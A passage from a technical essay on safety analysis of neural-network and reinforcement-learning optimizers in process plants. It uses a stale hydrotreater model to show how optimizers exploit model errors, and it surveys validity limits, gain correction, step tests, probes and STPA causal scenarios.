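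The peak temperature must stay below a limit, so underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the model predicts too high a peak for a setpoint, the optimizer rejects that setpoint and the refinery loses a little profit. If the model predicts too low a peak, the setpoint looks both safe and profitable, and the optimizer is likely to choose it. An engineer who checks the model on random records would see both kinds of error equally often, but the errors at the setpoints the optimizer chooses would mostly be underestimates.

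In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020), Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues measured the effect on a function whose true values they knew. They trained neural networks on eight sets of points with different shapes and searched each network for its lowest predicted value. In one version, the search could go anywhere inside the *convex hull* of the training points, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. One set was shaped like a banana, so its hull included the empty space inside the curve. The search found a point there with a predicted value of −5.2, but the function's actual value at that point is about +3.3, an error of 8.52. When the search had to stay close to the training points, it found a predicted minimum of −4.3 with an error of 0.11.

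A policy trained in a simulator finds errors in the same way, but more slowly. Whenever the simulator predicts too good a result for a command, training makes that command more likely. Q-learning has this problem even without a simulator, because its update uses the highest estimated value in the next situation, and the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

### Accurate predictions and good setpoints

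If average accuracy doesn't protect the plant, engineers need another standard for models. *Model adequacy requirements for optimizing plant operations* (Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor, 1994) proposes one for real-time optimization, which recalculates a plant's most profitable setpoints while the plant runs. A model is *adequate* if its optimum can coincide with that of the real process.

A small example shows how far this is from accuracy. Let u be the inlet's distance above its normal temperature, and suppose the plant's hourly profit, in some unit, is

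profit = 100 − (u − 4)².

The plant's profit is 100 − (u − 4)², so the best u is 4. A model that predicts 60 − (u − 4)² is 40 too low everywhere, but its optimum is also 4. Now suppose the records contain only u = 0, 1 and 2, where the profit is 84, 91 and 96. The straight line 84.3 + 6u fits these points to within 0.7. It has no maximum, so an optimizer using it will raise the inlet as far as it can. At u = 10, the line predicts a profit of 144, but the plant earns 64.

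When no limit constrains the plant's best setpoint, an adequate model has zero slope and curves downward there. When a limit does constrain it, the model also has to put that limit in the right place, which a bias update can do. Forbes and Marlin (1994), in *Model Accuracy for Economic Optimizing Controllers*, show that in problems with linear limits, bias updates lead to the plant's true optimum if the model meets their accuracy criterion and the feedback is suitably filtered.

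The stale hydrotreater model can pass this test. Profit rises with the inlet temperature in both the model and the plant, so both have their optimum at the limit, and with a gain of 1.5 instead of 2.4 the bias updates eventually bring the plant to it. However, the peak temperature still reaches 412 °C on the first move. A hazard analyst therefore also has to consider the path the optimizer takes, because adequacy concerns only where it ends up.

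Retraining a model doesn't necessarily make it adequate. In *Model Parameterization Tailored to Real-time Optimization*, Chachuat, Srinivasan and Bonvin (2008) discuss optimizers that refit their model to new measurements before each search. If the model's form is wrong, they write, the point such an optimizer reaches "becomes anybody's guess", because the fit minimizes prediction error, which may have little to do with profit or limits.

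They also explain why many plants correct only the bias. Limits are easier to measure than slopes, and for small model errors, misplacing a limit reduces profit in proportion to the error, while choosing the wrong point along the limit reduces it only in proportion to the error's square. The argument makes economic sense, but a bias update leaves the slopes unchanged, including the gain that determines the size of the overshoot.

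### Penalties for unfamiliar commands

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy entirely from records, without letting it try anything on the plant. A policy trained this way is known to drift toward commands that the records don't cover, where no data corrects an overestimate of how well a command will work. The usual remedy, called pessimism, is to lower the estimates for commands that differ from those in the records.

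DeepThermal optimizes combustion in coal-fired power stations. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained it on one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors, sampled every 20 to 30 seconds. They first trained an LSTM simulator, whose three blocks model the coal mills, the burner and the steam circuit. They then trained a policy on a mixture of real and simulated records. The reward is mostly combustion efficiency, with a smaller weight on lower NOx emissions. A separate network estimates how often the policy will break safety limits, and training lowers the policy's score when that estimate is too high.

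The simulated records pass through two filters, which Zhan and colleagues call "restrictive exploration":

- The first filter adds small random changes to the simulator's inputs and measures how much its predictions vary. If they vary more than a set threshold, the program discards the record, on the assumption that the simulator is unreliable there.
- The second filter uses another network to estimate how common that combination of plant state and command is in the real data. Common combinations keep their full reward. For rare ones, the program divides the reward by 1 + κ × (threshold − estimated density), where κ sets the severity. With κ = 5, the value in their benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward.

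The second filter is less strict than an outright ban, so the policy can still learn to outperform the operators whose records it was trained on. On standard simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat most competing methods.

Zhan and colleagues report that four large coal-fired plants in China use DeepThermal. Operators read its recommendations on a screen and decide whether to follow them, so it does not write setpoints itself. In six tests at two of the plants, most lasting between one and one and a half hours, the highest combustion efficiency was 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above the starting value. The highest of many fluctuating readings would be somewhat above the first one even if the recommendations had no effect, so the true gain is probably smaller.

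Zhan and colleagues published the final version in 2022, and similar methods have since controlled equipment directly. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a data center's air-cooling units in closed loop. They report energy savings of 14–21% over 2,000 hours of experiments, without breaking any limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier project by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, which saved about 9% and 13% at two sites but had difficulty with offline data and constraints. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment still lags behind the algorithms.

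The data center only partly tests how a learned optimizer handles a changing plant. Zhan and colleagues note on the project's page that server loads and the servers' physical locations change often, which keeps altering the temperatures in the room. Such frequent changes probably appear many times in the training records, whereas catalyst changes are years apart.

### Limits drawn around the training data

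Engineers can also forbid unfamiliar setpoints outright. Most set an upper and lower bound on each input, and together these bounds form a box. Schweidtmann and colleagues object that industrial data rarely fill the box. If operators ran the hydrotreater hot only with mild feeds and cool only with reactive ones, the box would still allow a hot inlet with a reactive feed. The convex hull of the data excludes some of these untried combinations, but it still includes dents and holes in the data, as in the banana example.

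Their alternative is a *one-class support vector machine*, a classifier that learns the outline of a single set of data. It places a bump on selected training points x₁, x₂ and so on, and accepts a new point x if the bumps add up to enough there:

α₁ exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + α₂ exp(−γ‖x − x₂‖²) + … ≥ ρ.

Training sets the weights α and the threshold ρ. The engineer chooses γ, which controls the width of the bumps, and the largest fraction of training points that may fall outside the outline. Schweidtmann and colleagues set this fraction to 3% in their test problems. The optimizer then searches only where the inequality holds. Across the eight sets of points, the largest error at the chosen optimum was 0.70 with this constraint and 8.52 with the convex hull.

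They also tried the method on records from a refinery's sulfur recovery unit in Italy. The networks had 20 inputs, and a preliminary analysis found several holes and a separate cluster in the data, which a hull would not have captured. The search took a third of a second to find an air flow for which the predicted gas mixture was almost ideal. They had no physical model of the unit to test that air flow on, so the example shows that the calculation is practical but not whether the air flow was a good one.

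If a hydrotreater's classifier can treat 3% of a year's data as outliers, it could leave a three-day restart entirely outside its outline, because the restart records make up less than 1% of the data. The optimizer would then have no permitted setpoint during a restart, so the engineers would have to decide in advance what it should do, and the obvious choice is to hand control back to the operators.

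### Familiar setpoints on fresh catalyst

Both remedies keep the optimizer close to its training data, which helps if the plant still behaves as it did when the historian stored those data. After a catalyst change, staying close to the old data can make matters worse.

Operators run old catalyst hotter. Suppose the past year's records cover inlet temperatures from 336 to 348 °C, a rise of 1 °C a month. The refinery then loads fresh catalyst and restarts at 330 °C, with the peak at 380 °C. The true gain is now 2.4, so the highest safe inlet temperature is 330 + 20 ÷ 2.4 = 338.3 °C. About four-fifths of the recorded range is therefore unsafe. Using the stale model, the optimizer chooses 343.3 °C, near the middle of that range. A validity limit on the inlet temperature would accept 343.3 °C and reject 330 °C, where the reactor is running safely. A penalty for unfamiliar commands would push the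 inlet temperature up.

DeepThermal's first filter would not help either. It measures how strongly the simulator's predictions respond to small changes in the inputs. If the inlet temperature varies by 0.1 °C, the predicted peak varies by 0.15 °C with the old gain and by 0.24 °C with the correct one. The stale simulator looks more reliable by this measure because it underestimates the response.

Some other methods train several networks and treat a prediction as unreliable when the networks disagree. If all of them were trained on records of the old catalyst, they can all predict a gain close to 1.5. Disagreement indicates where training data were scarce, but here the records are plentiful and out of date.

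A check on several measurements together is more likely to detect the change. With the old catalyst, an inlet at 330 °C would probably have produced a peak below 380 °C, so this pair of readings may be new even if each reading has occurred before. The check would have to run on live measurements, whereas Zhan and colleagues apply their filters to simulated records during training. It could also only flag unfamiliar plant behavior, not identify a safe setpoint.

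Zhan and colleagues left out very old records because equipment had since been altered or had deteriorated, and they designed DeepThermal to be retrained every few months. This suits gradual wear, but when the hydrotreater restarts with new catalyst, even the newest records in the historian come from operation with the old catalyst.

### Measuring the gain again

*Modifier adaptation* takes its corrections from the running plant. It keeps the old model and adds two terms to each limit:

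corrected peak = predicted peak + bias + gain correction × (new inlet − present inlet).

The bias is the measured peak temperature minus the predicted one at the current inlet temperature. The gain correction is the plant's gain minus the model's, here 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. With both corrections, the optimizer uses a gain of 2.4, raises the inlet temperature by 8.3 °C and brings the peak to 400 °C in one move. A similar term corrects the slope of the profit. Chachuat and colleagues show that if the corrections are accurate and the scheme converges, it reaches a local optimum of the real plant.

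*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) explains that the method does not directly learn a better model. This helps after a catalyst change, because the corrections need far less data than retraining a network. It also means somebody has to measure the plant's gain, which is the difficult part.

The simplest way to estimate the gain is a step test that changes the inlet temperature by 1 °C and compares the peak temperature before and after. If each reading has a typical error of 0.5 °C, the difference between two readings has a typical error of about 0.7 °C. The estimated gain could easily be 1.7, and the optimizer's next full move would then take the peak to 408 °C. Averaging many readings reduces the error if the feed stays the same in the meantime. Every manipulated variable needs its own test, so for an optimizer with 10 of them, on a plant that takes four hours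 to settle, one round of tests would take 40 hours.

Chachuat and colleagues call estimating these slopes perhaps the major bottleneck of the method, and they cite a comparison in which ordinary refitting could outperform slope correction when measurements were noisy. Engineers can save time by estimating slopes from earlier operating points, but after a catalyst reload, those points were measured with the old catalyst.

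The usual protection against noise has a similar drawback because it corrects the model gradually. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) gives an update rule that moves each correction only part of the way toward its newly measured value. If the software moves it 30% of the way each time, the optimizer's gain goes from 1.5 to 1.77, then 1.96, then 2.09. If the optimizer made its full setpoint change after the first update, the peak would still reach 407 °C. After a known equipment change, it would be safer for the engineers to average enough readings, then discard the old correction and accept the new measurement in full.

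del Rio Chanona and colleagues also propose learning the difference between plant and model with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a curve together with its uncertainty. They confine each move to a *trust region* around the present setpoint and adjust its size according to how well the corrected model has been predicting. They tested this only in numerical examples, including a simulated bioreactor with a dozen decision variables.

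The gain correction is also accurate only near the conditions of the test, a weakness that a trust region addresses by limiting the size of each move. If the gain is 2.4 at a peak of 380 °C but averages 3 on the way to 400 °C, the move of 8.3 °C takes the peak to 405 °C. With moves of 2 °C and a new measurement after each, the optimizer could follow the gain as it grows. But a trust region that has widened over months of good predictions on old catalyst will stay wide at the restart unless somebody resets it.

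## How can analysts find out what the optimizer believes?

In the examples of the stale hydrotreater model, the optimizer assumed a gain of 1.5 and the reactor had a gain of 2.4. Analysts at a real refinery start with neither number. They have to extract the optimizer's gain from a neural network, and get the reactor's gain from a plant test or from the plant's engineers.

How much analysts can find out depends on what the vendor gives them. With only a list of the optimizer's inputs, they can run one useful test. Most other tests require a copy of the network that analysts can run offline, and a few require the training records or the network's internal values.

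### Conditions the inputs cannot distinguish

Analysts can use the list of inputs to look for two plant conditions that need different setpoints but give the optimizer identical inputs, like the two reactors whose records matched for two hours. The optimizer's setpoint will be wrong for at least one of the two conditions. Its process model can't distinguish them, and further training on the same inputs can't change that.

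Analysts can start with the context of an unsafe control action. For the hydrotreater, that context is a reactor full of fresh catalyst, so they ask what other condition could produce the same readings. They can ask the same question about other dangerous conditions.

| Dangerous condition | Condition with the same readings | Input that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh catalyst with a mild feed | Old catalyst with a reactive feed | Days since the reload |
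| A hot spot between two thermometers | An evenly heated bed | Another thermometer in the bed |
| A hot bed whose thermometer reads 10 °C low | A cooler bed with an accurate thermometer | A second thermometer at the same point |

Analysts should work from the inputs that reach the network, which may be far fewer than the plant's instruments. In the cooling project by DeepMind, Google and Trane, Mankowitz and colleagues used 50 of the 176 available observations. The other 126 could not affect the network's predictions, though they may have been useful to the building's staff. Clipping can also give the network the same input for two different conditions, as in the earlier example of a restart at 290 °C.

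If the network receives a window of past measurements, two conditions count as identical only when the whole window matches. When the windows differ, the test is inconclusive, because the network may have learned to ignore the difference.

### Step tests on the learned model

If the optimizer contains a separate model of the plant, analysts can run a step test on the network instead of the reactor. Linares and Spinner describe how oPRO.ai's software does this. It picks a range of operating conditions from the plant's history. For each condition, it holds the manipulated variables fixed until the network's predictions settle, so that movements already under way don't distort the result. It then changes one input by a step and plots the predicted response.

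A conventional linear controller has one response curve for each input-output pair. The neural network gives a family of curves, one for each operating condition. Engineers can read from them how far the output moves and how long it takes to settle. Linares and Spinner check that the output moves in the right direction, that the gains make sense across the whole operating range, and that the predictions are accurate. If a gain changes sign somewhere in the range, there must be a physical reason for it in the process.

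A computer can check the direction under far more conditions than an engineer can inspect by eye. For their models of buildings, Di Natale and colleagues write the requirement as a derivative:

∂(room temperature at a later step) ÷ ∂(heating power now) > 0,

which must hold at every later step. They set similar conditions for the temperature outdoors and in neighboring rooms. For the hydrotreater, engineers could calculate how the predicted peak changes with the inlet setpoint at each of the year's 525,000 records and list every record where the sign is wrong.

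A step test directly shows what the optimizer believes about the plant's dynamics, but not whether that belief is true. The stale hydrotreater model would pass all three of oPRO.ai's checks because it predicts that heating the inlet heats the bed, its gains stay close to 1.5, and its predictions match held-out records from the old catalyst. The software can't plot a curve for fresh catalyst because it takes its operating conditions from a history that contains no fresh-catalyst data. An engineer who has read Miller's advice on restarts would expect a larger gain after a reload, and could at least object that the curves never show one.

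Changing one input at a time also misses combinations. The optimizer may raise the inlet temperature and cut the hydrogen flow together, and the combined effect on the peak could exceed the sum of the separate effects. With 10 manipulated variables, there are 45 pairs to test.

Mankowitz and colleagues used tests of this kind to find a serious fault in their network, which predicted a building's energy use and 24 constrained measurements from 50 observations and 12 possible control actions. When they varied the actions, the predictions often did not change. The network had learned to predict from the state of the plant alone. Its prediction error was still low because the building's rule-based controller had kept many of the actions constant throughout the records. An optimizer that searched this network would have chosen between actions with no information about their effects.

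The team turned its knowledge of the equipment into unit tests, which are small automatic checks. One test takes a recorded moment when the chillers were set to 42 °F, moves that setpoint by half a degree, and compares the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. Another changes the number of chillers. In the building's records, two chillers used more energy than one at a cooling load of 200 tons but less at 800 tons, so a test that expected a second chiller always to raise energy use, or always to lower it, would have failed a correct model.

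Mankowitz and colleagues collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score:

score = average of (|predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size of the change).

This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They improved it by giving each part of the network fewer inputs, even though this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The network still did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. They solved this by training only on data from the learned controller's operation, which was more varied, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

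The expected changes came from experts and from the building's records, and the records could introduce the same confounding into the tests as into the network. The team tried to limit this by comparing only similar situations, such as hours with low load. They did not have time to measure how much the unit tests contributed to the energy savings.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong model

The cooling network's low prediction error was misleading, and other work has found the same problem. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* describes an LSTM that fit its training data closely but predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on.

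Two studies of *transformers*, the type of network behind large language models, examine this more closely. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers to give turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes after the street lengths were randomly altered, and one from random walks.

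All three learned to give legal turns nearly 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then tested them on pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a correct map would accept the same continuations after both routes. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal ones, as a road closure might, and counted how many trips still followed real streets to the destination.

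| | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same continuations after two routes to one place | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips with 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips with 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

They also tried to reconstruct the street map that each network's directions implied. The maps included streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. To check whether random errors could have caused this, they added errors at the same rate to correct routes. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

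Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why a program can have high one-step accuracy without tracking the state of the system. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board. A plant in steady operation is similarly easy to predict one minute ahead, since the next reading is usually close to the last.

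The second study used planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.) They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

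m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

This experiment tests what the network learns from a small amount of extra training, which is not quite the same as what it computes when it predicts an orbit. The result also depended on how the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training.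 When the network received only the last two positions, the researchers could read the gravitational force from its internal numbers almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). When it received 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse instead, and its predictions were more accurate than with two.

These results only partly apply to plants. A plant model normally receives continuous measurements, so it doesn't have the problem with bins. The route tests apply only to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, but a reactor is continuous and noisy. The orbit network modeled planets, which no one controls, so it never had to predict the effect of a command. Engineers also can't fix a hydrotreater model by shortening its window to two readings, because it may need a longer history to infer the catalyst's activity.

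The finding about training data probably carries over best to plant optimizers. In the taxi study, the network trained on random walks coped with detours far better than those trained on efficient routes. The study also found that, in the board game Othello, a network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, while one trained on synthetic games continued to play almost perfectly. Records of a well-run plant resemble efficient routes and championship games, since competent operators rarely change a setting without a reason. Step tests produce data closer to random walks. The cooling project is consistent with this, since the team turned to data from varied operation to teach its network the effect of the pumps.

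### Response tests on a policy

A policy makes no predictions to inspect, so analysts change its inputs and record the setpoint it writes. Suppose they raise the peak temperature in a recorded situation by 6 °C throughout the policy's input window, and the policy lowers the inlet setpoint by 4 °C. That correction would be right if the gain were 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. On fresh catalyst, where the gain is 2.4, a cut of 2.5 °C would be enough.

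Cutting the inlet temperature too much errs on the safe side, but the same policy may also raise it by 4 °C when the peak is 6 °C below target. On fresh catalyst, the peak would then rise by 9.6 °C and end up 3.6 °C above target.

The inferred gain depends on how cautiously the policy makes corrections. If training has taught it to make only half of each correction, a cut of 4 °C would fit an assumed gain of 0.75. Varying the policy's goals as well, as Richens and colleagues do, can help separate this caution from the assumed gain.

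Response tests are better at showing which observations affect the setpoint. If the policy receives the number of days since the reload, the analysts can change that number from 700 to 1 in many recorded situations. If the setpoint never moves, the policy does not use the catalyst's age. They can also change only the previous setpoint. If the new setpoint follows it degree for degree and hardly responds to the bed temperatures, the policy has probably learned to copy the operators' last command.

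To test how the optimizer responds to a hot bed, analysts should change all the related temperatures together, in the proportions found in the records. If one thermometer reading rises by 6 °C and its neighbors stay the same, the inputs fit a faulty sensor better than a hot bed. Changing a single reading is still useful because it shows how far one faulty sensor can move the setpoint.

### Perturbation tests in a simulator

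A response test stops after one command. In a perturbation test, the policy controls a simulated process while the analysts vary the process or its sensors and watch for hazards. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) build a version of STPA around such tests. They divide a learned policy's mission into phases and run experiments to look for unsafe behavior.

Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They trained a policy for 20 million steps to handle the entire flight, then divided the flight into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, in which the drone must fly around a tree to a point on the other side. The method allows many perturbations, including noisy or delayed sensors, slow actuators and fog, but the reported tests vary only the wind and the arrangement of trees.

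| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles don't vary in size. The evidence for this limit is weak because they evaluated the policy over 20 episodes, where a 95% success rate means one failure. A policy that fails in 20% of flights would have a 7% chance of failing at most once in 20.

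The success rate also leaves out one of the hazards in the paper's hazard analysis, flying within 0.25 meters of an obstacle. The policy did this even in conditions the paper calls safe. In calm air, the drone got past the single tree every time but sometimes flew within that distance. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of flights and came too close several times.

They trace most of the failures to avoidance maneuvers that were too weak or, in wind, sometimes too strong. To correct this, they added 3-million-step training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They omit the retraining results for lack of space, so the paper doesn't show whether the changes worked.

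Perturbation tests show where a policy's assumptions stop holding, but they don't identify the false belief. If the drone fails in a strong wind, its policy may have relied on a wrong estimate of how fast the drone was drifting (an error about its state) or of how strongly it would respond to the motors (an error about its dynamics). Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can relate failures to conditions only statistically.

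For a plant optimizer, analysts can narrow the cause by perturbing the sensors and the process separately. If they make a simulated thermometer read low and leave the reactor alone, any new hazard comes from a false state belief. If they keep the readings accurate and change the reactor's gain, the fault lies in the dynamics belief. With the stale model's gain of 1.5 and a first move of 13.3 °C from a peak of 380 °C, the results for different reactors would be:

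| Reactor's true gain | Peak after one full move (limit: 400 °C) | Largest overshoot with moves capped at 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 400 °C | 0 °C |
| 1.8 | 404 °C | 0.6 °C |
| 2.4 | 412 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 3.0 | 420 °C | 3.0 °C |

If the refinery can tolerate an overshoot of 2 °C, the capped optimizer is acceptable up to a gain of 2.5. This limit is more useful than a success rate because engineers can compare it with the gain they expect from a new catalyst.

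The simulator has to be independent of the optimizer. If engineers test a policy in the learned simulator they trained it in, the policy and the simulator will both be based on a gain of 1.5, so the test won't reveal an error in that value. Analysts need either a physical model of the reactor or a simulator whose gain they can set.

### Disagreement between networks and gaps in the records

Analysts with access to the training software and records can also find out where the optimizer's beliefs are based on little data. One way is to train an *ensemble*, a group of networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and see where their predictions disagree.

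Mankowitz and colleagues used this disagreement to make their controller more cautious. For a measurement with an upper limit, it considered an action only if

average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit,

where the spread is the standard deviation across the ensemble and α sets the degree of caution. If a hydrotreater's networks predicted a peak of 396 °C on average with a spread of 3 °C, an α of 2 would give 402 °C, and the controller would reject the setpoint. Analysts can calculate the same spread over a grid of inlet temperatures and feed types to see where the networks disagree.

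A coverage map is simpler and needs no extra networks. Analysts divide the ranges of two or more variables into cells and count the training records in each cell. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* notes that people heat buildings in cold weather and cool them in hot weather. The cell for heating in summer therefore stays nearly empty, no matter how many years of data the owner collects.

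Analysts have to choose a few variables to map, which they can identify from the contexts of the unsafe control actions. A map of ten variables with ten intervals each would have 10 billion cells, and a year of one-minute records would leave almost all of them empty. For the hydrotreater, one axis should be the number of days since the reload. If the records begin halfway through a catalyst's life, the column for the first month will be empty. Without that axis, the same records could fill every cell and hide the gap.

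The predictions of an ensemble's networks can also agree and be wrong. Suppose the records contain equal amounts of data from the two indistinguishable reactors in the earlier example, whose outlets are 9 °C and 12 °C above normal. Every network will learn to predict about 10.5 °C, so the spread is close to zero, but each prediction is wrong by about 1.5 °C. Analysts can find this kind of error by plotting the prediction errors. If they form two groups, at +1.5 °C and −1.5 °C, the network is probably missing a variable. Networks with the same design may also extend a trend in the same way into a region without data, so agreement in an empty cell is not good evidence that the predictions are right.

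### Reading the network's internal activations

The remaining method needs access to the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, such as an LSTM's hidden state. Engineers record the activations together with some plant condition they already know, such as the number of days since the reload. They then fit a simple formula, usually linear, called a *probe*, which estimates the condition from the activations. If the probe estimates the condition accurately on new records, the activations contain information about it.

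Probing for a state belief is more direct than guessing it from commands. A probe could show, for instance, whether a recurrent optimizer has inferred the catalyst's activity from recent measurements, even though no instrument reports it. But the result can mislead if the condition is correlated with another variable. In records from one catalyst load, the inlet temperature rises with the catalyst's age, so a probe for age might only be detecting temperature. Analysts should therefore check whether the same formula works equally well on the raw inputs, and test the probe on weeks when operators changed the inlet temperature for other reasons.

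A network may also discard information that its inputs contain. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict the next move in Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but many of them allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The networks had kept enough information for their original task. A plant model trained on steady operation could similarly treat fresh and old catalyst as the same if both usually lead to the same next readings.

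A network may retain information without using it. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues could read the current intersection from the three networks' activations in 91%, 92% and 99% of cases. Yet even the network with 99% treated half of the pairs of routes to the same place inconsistently. The orbit study adds that a probe can't show which of several readable descriptions the network relies on.

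The experiments by Liu and colleagues show how easily a probe could mislead an analyst. In their network with the 100-position window, a probe for the gravitational force reached an R² of about 0.9. An analyst who looked only for the force might conclude that the network was calculating it. But a probe for the shape of the ellipse reached 0.998, which suggests that the network was fitting a curve. Liu and colleagues note that probing requires researchers to know in advance what to look for.

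Analysts can test whether the network uses a piece of information by combining a probe with a step test. They run the step test from a recorded condition, then shift the hidden state in the direction that the probe associates with fresh catalyst and repeat the test. If the predicted gain moves from 1.5 toward 2.4, the information affects the network's dynamics belief. If it stays at 1.5, the network may represent the catalyst as fresh but still predict the old catalyst's response. The shift can produce a hidden state that never occurs in operation, so analysts should repeat the comparison with real records from fresh and old catalyst if the refinery has them.

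## How should analysts write the causal scenarios?

Step tests and response tests give analysts a number, such as a learned gain of 1.5. A causal scenario uses that number to explain how the reactor overheats, and the explanation leads to a constraint that engineers can test. The hydrotreater analysis starts from this unsafe control action:

> UCA-1: The optimizer provides an inlet temperature setpoint more than 2 °C above the present one, in a single move, while the reactor contains fresh catalyst. [H-1: the reactor bed exceeds its temperature limit]

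Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" where they don't have a number yet. The figure of 2 °C here assumes that the refinery's engineers expect a gain of at most 3 on fresh catalyst and want no single move to heat the hottest point by more than 6 °C. "Fresh" also needs a definition, and the first 30 days after a reload would fit Miller's advice to approach the intended conditions over a month.

Inverting the UCA gives the constraint that the optimizer must not raise the setpoint by more than 2 °C in one move while the catalyst is fresh. Engineers could enforce this with a clamp in the DCS, but analysts should still write scenarios, for three reasons. First, an optimizer whose gain has the wrong sign would still heat an overheated bed, 2 °C at a time. Second, the clamp depends on the catalyst's age and could receive the same outdated reload date as the optimizer. Third, seven moves of 2 °C at five-minute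 intervals would raise the inlet by 14 °C in half an hour without violating the constraint. The analysts therefore need a second UCA for raising the setpoint again before the bed has settled.

### Five routes to the same command

A complete scenario gives the true condition of the plant, the controller's belief, the reason for that belief, the command and the hazard. The five scenarios below use the same reactor as before. Its hottest point starts at 380 °C and has a limit of 400 °C, and the true gain is 2.4.

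> Scenario 1. The refinery reloads the reactor with new catalyst and restarts it on a mild feed. The optimizer raises the inlet setpoint by 13.3 °C [UCA-1] because its model predicts a gain of 1.5, the same as for old catalyst with a reactive feed. The predictions match because every model input has the same value in both cases. The engineers had chosen the inputs from a year of records in which the catalyst never changed. They left out a column identifying the catalyst because it would have been constant. The hottest point reaches 412 °C [H-1].

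The necessary feedback does not exist, in the Handbook's terms. A testable constraint is that the optimizer must receive the date of the last reload and must not write setpoints after a shutdown until an operator has confirmed that date. Engineers can simulate a restart with an unconfirmed date and check that no setpoint reaches the DCS.

> Scenario 2. The optimizer receives the number of days since the last catalyst reload. Its training records cover days 350 to 715 of a single catalyst load. The gain hardly changed over that period, so the network learned to give this input almost no weight. After the next reload, the input correctly changes to 1, but the model still predicts a gain of 1.5. The optimizer raises the setpoint by 13.3 °C [UCA-1], and the hottest point reaches 412 °C [H-1].

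In this scenario, the feedback is correct but the controller does not use it. An analyst who wrote only the first scenario might add the input and consider the problem solved. The constraint must also cover the network's response. When engineers set the number of days to 1 and the other inputs to restart conditions, the predicted gain must be at least 1.9. With moves of 2 °C, a model gain of 1.9 limits the overshoot to 2 × (2.4 − 1.9) = 1 °C.

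The engineers need an independent estimate of the true gain for this test, perhaps from an earlier reload or a physical model of the reactor. A network trained on one catalyst load will probably fail it, but the engineers will find that out before the restart.

> Scenario 3. Three weeks after the restart, engineers retrain the network on the new records. During those weeks, the operators lowered the inlet temperature whenever the feed released more heat, and nobody ran a step test. The retrained model has a gain of 1.5. The engineers approve it because it accurately predicts held-out records from the same three weeks. The optimizer raises the setpoint by 13.3 °C [UCA-1], and the hottest point reaches 412 °C [H-1].

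The retrained model could easily end up with the old gain. Suppose the true gain is 2.4, the controller's strength is 0.5, and the operators' unrelated moves vary as much as the feed disturbances. The earlier regression formula then gives a learned gain of (2.4 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 1.52. The engineers might see that the old and retrained models agree and conclude that the new catalyst had changed very little.

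None of the Handbook's four causes fits this scenario well. The closest is correct feedback that the controller misinterprets, but here the training program misinterpreted the records, before the optimizer used the new model. The constraint is that engineers must not put a retrained model into service if its gain is more than 0.5 below the gain from a step test on the current catalyst. Under the noise assumptions used earlier, a 2 °C step with an hour of readings on either side measures the gain to within about 0.05, which is precise enough to check this limit.

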